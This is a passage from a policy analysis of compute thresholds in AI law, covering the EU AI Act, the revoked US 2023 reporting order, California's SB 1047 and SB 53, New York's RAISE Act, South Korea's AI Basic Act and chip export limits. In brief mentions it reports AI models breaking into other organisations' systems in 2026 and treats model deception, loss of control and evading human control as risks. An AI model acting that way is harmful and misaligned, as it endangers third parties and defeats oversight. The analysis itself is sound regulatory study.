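A published schedule would make those changes predictable, but it would also commit the EU to a forecast. Suppose the threshold started at 10^26 when the largest run was 5 × 10^26, and rose fivefold a year, in line with the recent trend. If the largest run then grew only twofold a year, it would reach 2 × 10^27 after two years. The threshold would be 2.5 × 10^27, so the presumption would apply to no model. The schedule would also need a rule for older models, because a model does not become less capable when the threshold passes it.

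Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year instead. Each would look at how many models the threshold covers, what recent models can do and how much more efficient training has become. Such reviews could respond to a slowdown, but the procedure for delegated acts is slow. The objection period alone lasts three to six months, so a change would barely take effect before the next review began.

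The third design follows from the same study's recommendation that the threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI's database similarly defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released. A relative legal threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable however fast the industry grew. But the company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP could not tell whether it would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors were training in secret. The authority would also need information from companies all over the world, including some that do not sell in the EU and are not required to give it any.

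The study also describes an approximation that is easier to apply, in which the threshold is a tenth of the largest known training run. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, that would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models had estimates at or above that level, and up to eight models without estimates might also have reached it, for a total close to the study's target. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered between two and ten models. In Epoch AI's median projection, a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches the target only for part of 2026, before the number of models covered exceeds it.

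If the threshold is tied to a single training run, one company's unusually large project could raise it and exempt everyone else. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest the general trend among frontier models as a more stable basis. If the authority calculated the threshold from that trend and published it some months ahead, providers would have nearly as much certainty as they have now. This seems the most workable way to keep a compute threshold useful.

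Any increase in the threshold would, however, leave the AI Office without some of the data it needs to set the next one. Providers of models between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to send notices. The Office could still ask most of them for their documentation, but providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class don't have to keep it. Article 52 ties the notice to the same condition as the Article 55 duties, so the Commission cannot raise the threshold for those duties and leave the notice at 10^25. Separating them would require an amendment to the Act.

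Capability tests measure something closer to what the law is concerned with. The Act already allows them, and the industry submission calls them the best metric. It also explains that the law cannot yet rely on them alone because leading models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and nobody has standardised how to run them. In May 2026, Tech Jack Solutions reported that the best models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, clustered between the high 80s and 90%. A cut-off within that range would separate models that hardly differ.

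A rule based on scores alone would also give up the early notice that the Commission now receives. Providers could influence their scores through the tools and the amount of inference compute they allow in the test. To guard against this, the authority would have to run the tests itself or supervise them closely, which takes far more work than checking a training compute total.

The industry submission proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. This would help companies with large but mediocre models, because they could use the tests to take those models out of the class. A company with a small but very capable model would have no reason to choose a test. Tests would cover capable models below the threshold only if they could also bring models into the class, for example if the Commission set a benchmark score that triggers a duty to notify.

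### The objection from technological neutrality

EU lawmakers generally try not to favour one technology over another, so that rules remain valid when technology changes and companies don't choose a design just to avoid them. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the compute thresholds are "a significant shift away from technological neutrality". They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. Four members gave the paper support or input: Amazon, Microsoft, the Indian technology company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT. Amazon and Microsoft have an interest in the rules because they develop models and rent out computing power. According to the paper, the four bear no responsibility for its contents.

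Meyers and colleagues contrast the thresholds with the first version of the Act, which defined AI systems in neutral terms. They doubt that training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, to estimate a model's risk, and they think techniques such as distillation may quickly make it a poor proxy. They recommend that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds.

The threshold does treat techniques differently. If two companies sell equally capable models, but one trained its model from scratch and the other distilled a competitor's, the Article 55 duties may apply only to the first. This gives companies a reason unrelated to safety to prefer distillation.

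But the threshold is neutral in other respects. It counts operations the same way whatever the model's architecture, chips or type of data. The duties that follow are also neutral, because providers must assess and reduce risks but can choose how. And the figure creates only a presumption, which providers can contest and the Commission can bypass by designating a model itself. The objection is therefore a good reason to use those two routes more and to develop benchmarks for them. It doesn't justify dropping the threshold, because officials have no neutral test that works before a model is finished.

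The objection also does not support a move to 10^26, which would be no more neutral than 10^25. Another finding in the same paper weighs against raising the threshold. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk class have no comparable duty to monitor their models after release or report serious incidents, and do not have to share information about such incidents with the companies that build products on them. They see this as a gap in the Act, and a higher threshold would extend it to every model removed from the systemic-risk class.

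## The United States' federal reporting order of 2023 and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but did not require them to reduce risk. European industry later asked the Commission to adopt the same figure. The Commerce Department collected one round of answers and proposed two rules to make reporting regular, but had finished neither when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

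### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is useful in many contexts and is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. The European Commission takes the same view of systemic risk.

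A company can't be sure that a model meets this definition before the model exists. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions, and it supplied figures to use until then. They covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

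The order counted integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, as well as floating-point ones. The AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to say who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they protected those weights. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Until the federal standards agency NIST issued guidance, this meant any tests the company had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The order's wording did not require companies to run these tests.

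Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

The biological threshold covered specialised models that the EU's rules for general-purpose models leave out. These models did not fit the order's own definition well, because it also required a model to be useful in many contexts. A training run of 10^23 operations is also cheap enough that a university laboratory could have been required to report to the government.

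### A cluster at the speed line

A cluster that just met the order's speed figure, running at full speed, would reach the order's figure for models in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At a more realistic 40% of its peak, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, it would need

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 28.9 days

The cluster figure thus covered machines that could train a reportable model in about a month. At the H100's usual peak of 989 trillion operations per second, reaching that figure takes about 101,000 chips. But the order did not specify the arithmetic precision or whether to count "sparsity", a feature that lets chips skip zeros and doubles their advertised speed. With 8-bit arithmetic and sparsity, about 25,000 H100s would be enough.

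Smaller clusters can reach the same totals more slowly. The table assumes 40% of the usual peak.

| Cluster | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^23 operations | Over the cluster line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 80 years | 29 days | No |
| 16,384 H100s, as Meta used for Llama 3.1 | 179 days | 4.3 hours | No |
| A cluster at 10^20 operations per second | 28.9 days | 42 minutes | Yes |

Meta's cluster could have trained a reportable model in half a year, but it was too small to be reportable itself. The developer would still have had to report the model, so each reporting duty partly made up for gaps in the other. The cluster reports did not help with biological models, because a hundred chips can train a reportable one in a month.

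### The Defense Production Act

The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. One section allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can contribute. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industries.

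BIS set out the government's legal case in its proposal for regular reports in the Federal Register (2024). Manufacturers already use AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more manoeuvrable and accurate, and dual-use models could improve such equipment further. BIS argued that the government therefore needs to know how many companies can build these models, whether the models are reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS added that the government also needs to prepare for hostile states or groups that use such models.

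The law's wording is broad. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security, and BIS surveys routinely ask companies about their research, finances and supply chains. A single survey of AI developers therefore seems well within Commerce's power. An open-ended duty to report test results is harder to justify, because most of these models are commercial products and a test for self-replication has more to do with public safety than with military supply. On the government's reasoning, Commerce could demand regular reports from almost any industry with military customers. No court had ruled on the duty before the order was revoked.

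The legal basis also limited what the order could achieve, because a power to obtain information doesn't include a power to stop a training run or demand safeguards. A company could have reported alarming test results and still released the model the next day.

### Quarterly reports to the Commerce Department

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. In September it proposed to replace the survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements* (Clark, McGuinness and colleagues, 2024), a summary from the law firm Orrick, describes the aim as helping the government better understand what the models can do and how secure they are.

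Under the proposal, a company would have had to e-mail BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either in the six months after the notice was due. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, with shorter deadlines for corrections and clarifications. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

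Six months' notice is longer than the EU requires, but a quarterly schedule leaves gaps. If a company decided on a new run in late April and trained for 29 days, BIS might not hear of it until 15 July, after training had ended. Under the AI Act's two-week deadline, the company would have to report the same run near its start.

The proposal also changed the definition of a large cluster. It raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and excluded sparsity from the measure of computing speed. It dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not have avoided the reporting duty by splitting a cluster between two buildings joined by fast links.

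BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. At $200 an hour, that would cost each company about $67,000, roughly a thousandth of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler give as the cost of renting chips for one run of 10^26 operations. The reporting burden is therefore a weak objection to this rule. The objection would have grown stronger if the thresholds had stayed fixed while more companies crossed them, but the order required the Secretary to keep them up to date.

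The objection about trade secrets is more serious. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive". Its files would have held the locations of the largest clusters, each company's training plans for the next half-year and the measures that protected its model weights. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from them. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. This protects companies from disclosure to rivals but does not prevent a break-in, and BIS was still asking for advice on how to collect and store the data.

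### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

A foreign company can train a model on American chips by renting them over the internet instead of buying them. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a second rule to cover this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that the rule combined requirements from two presidential orders. Trump's order, signed on 19 January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers because hackers were renting American servers and quickly moving to new ones. Biden's order added reports on customers who train large models. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The emergency in this case was cyberattacks from abroad.

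Every American cloud provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. If the customer was foreign, or if a foreigner controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, the provider would have had to verify their identity. It would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers of its services did the same.

Providers would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run under the proposed text, which is reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. The report would have named the customer and estimated the number of operations, the start and completion dates and the type of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected its weights and listed certain security breaches in the past four years.

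The duty would have extended beyond ordinary rental. An American company that paid for a stake in a foreign firm partly with cloud credits would have had to report if it had reason to believe the firm would use them to train a large model. The civil penalty could have reached twice the value of the transaction, or $140 million for a $70 million rental.

Commerce left the definition of a large model to later rules. Until it wrote them, a model counted as large under Biden's order only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the speed threshold. A foreign customer that trained for half a year on a cluster the size of Meta's would have met only the first condition. The rule also did not treat American providers' foreign subsidiaries as American providers, so a customer could have rented from a subsidiary instead.

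Commerce first asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021, before anyone had proposed the training reports, and received 21. Many commenters supported record-keeping, but some thought skilled hackers would evade any identity check, and others warned that strict measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Someone who rents one server for a day can easily evade a check, but a customer who needs 100,000 chips for a month would find it much harder, because the provider has to plan for such an order and will want to know who is paying. Even then, a shell company might hide the real owner.

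Cost is a better objection to this rule than to the quarterly reports. The checks would have applied to every foreign customer who rented a server, even on a free trial, while only a handful of customers in the world could afford a run of 10^26 operations. A rule aimed only at large training runs could have required checks only for large orders.

### What reports add to a threshold

A threshold determines which duties a company has, but officials learn nothing from it unless someone reports, so the AI Act also requires a notice. The American order required more information than that notice contains, especially about hardware. Officials could have used a list of large clusters to compare the machines in the country with the training runs that companies declared. If the owner of a cluster at the speed threshold declared a single run of 10^26 operations in a quarter, that run would account for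 about a month of the cluster's work, and BIS could have asked about the other two months. The EU's data-centre reports don't identify AI training, so officials cannot use them for such a check.

Reports on plans would also have helped the government revise its figures. In September 2024 BIS wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The two models that Epoch AI later estimated to be above it, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, both came out after the order was revoked. The 10^26 threshold may therefore never have covered a model on the market while the order was in force, although the biological threshold was a thousand times lower. For general-purpose models, the order's practical value was the information it gave officials about clusters, plans and security.

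It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the government learned, because the survey answers are confidential. The reporting system was designed to cover only American companies and foreign customers of American clouds. Foreign developers with their own chips did not have to report, and the government's main tool for dealing with them was control over who could buy the chips.

### The revocation of January 2025

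Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to a March 2026 government notice on govinfo, the official publications site. The federal reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months.

Neither proposed rule became law. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the quarterly reporting requirement as a proposal two months before the revocation. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in FR Tracker's automated index of federal rules, showed no final version of the cloud rule in early 2026.

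The quarterly reports and the reports on foreign training runs were meant to carry out Biden's order, so they lost their purpose when Trump revoked it. The identity checks came from Trump's own 2021 order, which the March 2026 notice still cites as one of the steps against foreign cyberattacks. Commerce could therefore return to the checks without new instructions, but it would need a new basis for asking what the customers train.

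Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement order that directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and called for a national plan. The plan followed in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes it as applying mainly to the government, not to private companies.

### Early access, export controls and the accord of 2026

In 2026 the government began asking for access to the models themselves. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that calls for officials to work with companies on protecting computer systems against attack and American technology against theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, describes the testing framework that officials drew up under the order and reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and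 OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit advanced models for government tests up to 30 days before release, and the framework offers to protect their intellectual property in return.

Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had also invoked export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare called the combined result a licensing system in practice. A developer in Anthropic's position has far less certainty than one under a compute threshold, because it cannot predict whether officials will act.

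On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on what his administration calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

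These arrangements do not appear to depend on compute. The accord binds the companies that signed it, however much computation they use, and the action against Anthropic concerned two particular models. The testing framework may be an exception, because Goryachev mentions a "classified threshold", which could be a number of operations, a test score or something else. If it is a number of operations, a company outside the talks could not plan around it, and outsiders could not argue that it was too high or too low, as they do about the EU's figure.

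Early access gives officials better evidence of danger than Biden's reports did, because they can test the model themselves instead of reading the company's results. But they get access at most 30 days before release, after the company has finished and paid for training. The quarterly reports would have described a training run up to six months before it began, and the cluster reports would have shown where later runs could take place. For companies that train large models in the United States, public duties that begin at 10^26 operations now come from state laws, such as those of California and New York.

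## Compute thresholds in California, New York and South Korea

California, New York and South Korea have passed laws that impose safety duties for AI models trained with about 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The threshold comes from the 2023 US federal order, which has since been revoked. The Californian and New York laws also take into account the developer's revenue, and the South Korean law also takes into account how advanced and how risky the model is. The Californian and South Korean laws have applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from 1 January 2027.

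### SB 1047 and the test of training cost

California's legislature first tried to set a compute threshold in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have had the same duties as the original developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

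At Heim and Koessler's rough prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet the $100 million cost test. If a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, that number would have grown to about 5.7 × 10^26 after four years. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. The agency could therefore never have reached a cheap model such as DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million.

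Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required an outside audit every year from 2026. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

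The bill also tied fines to the cost of training compute. If a violation caused death, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of that cost, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that developers need safety protocols but objected to choosing which models to regulate by the cost and number of operations needed to develop them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that excluded them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

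The first objection is a reason to cover more models, but it does not explain why the largest should have no duties in the meantime. Acting on the second would mean regulating how models are used, as the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act did in 2021. That approach suits hiring software, whose purpose is known, but it works much less well for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because people who misuse it will not announce their purpose. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody can enforce such restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

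Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, pointed out that the veto message criticised it both for not going far enough and for going too far. In a statement from his office, he added that the veto left the companies under no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

### SB 53 and the test of revenue

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the law the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced models, and says it starts with transparency to build evidence for later rules.

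*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test, the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

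Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, with details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

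Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its model weights, but the company chooses its own safeguards. Release reports from large developers must summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These companies also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. California can therefore learn about a model that its developer never sells. Such a model may fall entirely outside the EU rules.

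The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, which is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $500 million. Smaller frontier developers face no such penalty, although their safety employees can sue them for retaliation.

SB 53 is unclear about whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a frontier developer. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could seem to have produced a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the start-up's own computing power counts. The EU's one-third rule and SB 1047's separate figure for fine-tuning are both clearer on this point.

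The threshold can change only through new legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to favour criteria that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Training compute is easy for developers to apply before training but harder for outsiders to verify, because they often have to estimate it.

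### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with its own cost test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models and over $5 million on at least one of them. The bill also defined distillation, and since an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million, the $5 million figure was presumably meant for smaller models distilled from larger ones.

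Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She had complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the cost tests with California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The new definitions do not mention distillation.

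The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's addresses and contacts and, if the developer is a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and the office may charge $1,000 for each day that it is missing or false. This registration resembles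 a licence, but the Act gives the office no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous.

The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask developers for their operation counts. It cannot change the 10^26 figure, but it can recommend updates in the annual reports it must produce from 2028.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how the Act moved towards the EU's model of a single law for all sectors. But the government cited the American standard when it set the Act's compute threshold at 10^26 in the implementing decree.

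Article 32 imposes safety duties on "high-performance" AI. A system has to meet three conditions, set out in Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it uses cutting-edge technology;
- its level of risk could broadly and significantly affect people's fundamental rights.

A model can therefore exceed 10^26 operations and still have no safety duties. An older model could presumably leave the class once its technology is no longer cutting-edge, so the list would not grow every year as the EU's does. The drawback is that developers can calculate a model's operations in advance but cannot be sure how officials will judge the other two conditions. Very few models were expected to qualify at first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

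The decree's threshold counts total operations, but Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* and ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* misstate it as 10^26 operations per second. That speed is a million times the one at which the American order required owners to report a computing cluster.

Developers of high-performance systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the ministry's notice requires the first report three months after confirmation that the duties apply, and further reports every year. The notice also requires a report within a month of a material change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident.

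South Korea's fines are very small. The ministry first orders a company that breaks the safety duties to correct or suspend what it is doing. If the company ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, about $22,000, or 0.03% of the cost of a $70 million training run. The order to suspend is a more serious threat than the fine. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and to investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

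*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, had warned that the Act's "blunt regulatory triggers" could misdirect oversight. The two extra conditions partly address this concern by sparing large but harmless models, but they don't extend oversight to dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### One developer under four laws

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in the EU, California, New York and South Korea. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the training run costs about $35 million.

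Only the EU treats the model as a possible large-scale danger. The company must keep technical documentation and notify the Commission, normally before training starts. It must also carry out the systemic-risk duties unless it successfully contests the classification. Any fine is capped at €15 million, because that is more than 3% of the company's revenue ($6 million).

The company files nothing under the California and New York laws, whatever its revenue, because its model is below 10^26 operations. In South Korea it has no safety report to file, but it must label AI-generated content and may need a local agent. According to KoreaTechDesk, the government requires an agent for foreign firms with global revenue above 1 trillion won (about $730 million), Korean AI sales above 10 billion won (about $7 million) or a million daily users. The company is below the first figure but could exceed either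 of the others.

The table adds two larger cases. New York's column of duties starts in 2027.

| Law | 5 × 10^25 operations, $200 million revenue | 2 × 10^26 operations, $200 million revenue | 2 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission and all systemic-risk duties | The same | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Short release report, and incident reports within 15 days | Also a safety framework, risk summaries and regular reports on internal use |
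| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing | Short release report, and incident reports within 72 hours | Also a safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use, a disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No safety duties | Safety duties if the model meets the other two conditions | The same |

The company could move from the first case towards the second without starting a new model. California and New York both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a further 5 × 10^25 operations would bring the model to their compute thresholds.

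### Regulating companies by size or spending

The revenue tests in California and New York are partly based on the broader idea of regulating companies instead of models. Under that approach, a company would have duties covering everything it builds once its size or its spending on AI research passed a set amount.

One reason is that many safeguards belong to a company rather than to a single model. A framework like the one SB 53 requires describes who reviews risks, how the company guards its model weights and what happens after an incident. Another reason is that a company can keep a capable model under a compute threshold. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to do so: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more inference compute. A law that applied to companies by size would still cover a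 large company that used any of these methods. Revenue is also easier to check than compute, because accountants already audit it.

SB 53 takes this approach on a small scale in its whistleblower rules. The rules cover any frontier developer, meaning a company with at least one model above 10^26 operations. They protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those trained with little computation.

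A revenue test alone would not work, since a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales may train no models. Research spending is closer to the activity that concerns lawmakers, and New York's original test of $100 million in total training costs was a version of this approach. But officials would have to decide which salaries, failed experiments and shared machines count as AI research, and companies could label their spending to suit those rules.

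The main reply is that small firms can build dangerous models. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that another law may then be needed.

A start-up with $1 billion from investors and no sales could pay for 14 training runs of 10^26 operations each. Because it has no sales, it would not be a large developer under SB 53 and would not have to publish a safety framework. A test based on research spending would cover this start-up. Neither that test nor a compute threshold would cover a company that builds a capable model for a few million dollars.

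Revenue is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a company can afford, but it poorly predicts how dangerous the company's models are. SB 53 also uses revenue to decide which developers can face civil penalties. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk therefore faces no civil penalty from the state, even though telling the truth would add nothing to its compliance costs.

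### Enforcement and federal opposition in 2026

Under SB 53, the public can see companies' frameworks and the reports that accompany model releases, but little of what developers tell the state, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from 1 January 2027 and will give only anonymous totals.

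California's SB 53 imposes a narrow duty to report. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Companies must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and deception by a model that materially increases such a risk. When OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems in summer 2026, neither company had to tell California unless one of these conditions was met. The European Commission reads "serious incident" more broadly, to include major security breaches that injure nobody.

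South Korea was in its grace period all year. On 20 July, the government amended the decree to implement parliament's changes to the Act, including a new definition of training data.

The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul still signed the RAISE Act that month, and she signed the amendments three months later.

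An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Both states let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, once state officials have accepted it as at least equivalent. New York would still receive a copy of each report.

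## Limits on chip exports as a way to ration computing power

In January 2025 the United States set numerical limits on how much AI computing power most countries could buy. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, allowed each country in a middle group to buy computing power equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were outside the group that could buy freely. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply.

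The European, Californian and Korean thresholds apply to whoever trains a model. An export limit applies earlier, to the hardware, and can affect developers who would never report to the American government. The United States also claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology or software, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

### Total processing performance

A limit on chips can't use total FLOP, because a chip can run for a week or for years. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

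TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the TPP is the same. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, exporters must use the number format that gives the highest TPP and ignore the speed gained by skipping zeros. These rules avoid an ambiguity in Biden's 2023 order, under which the threshold for reporting a cluster could be 25,000 or 101,000 H100s.

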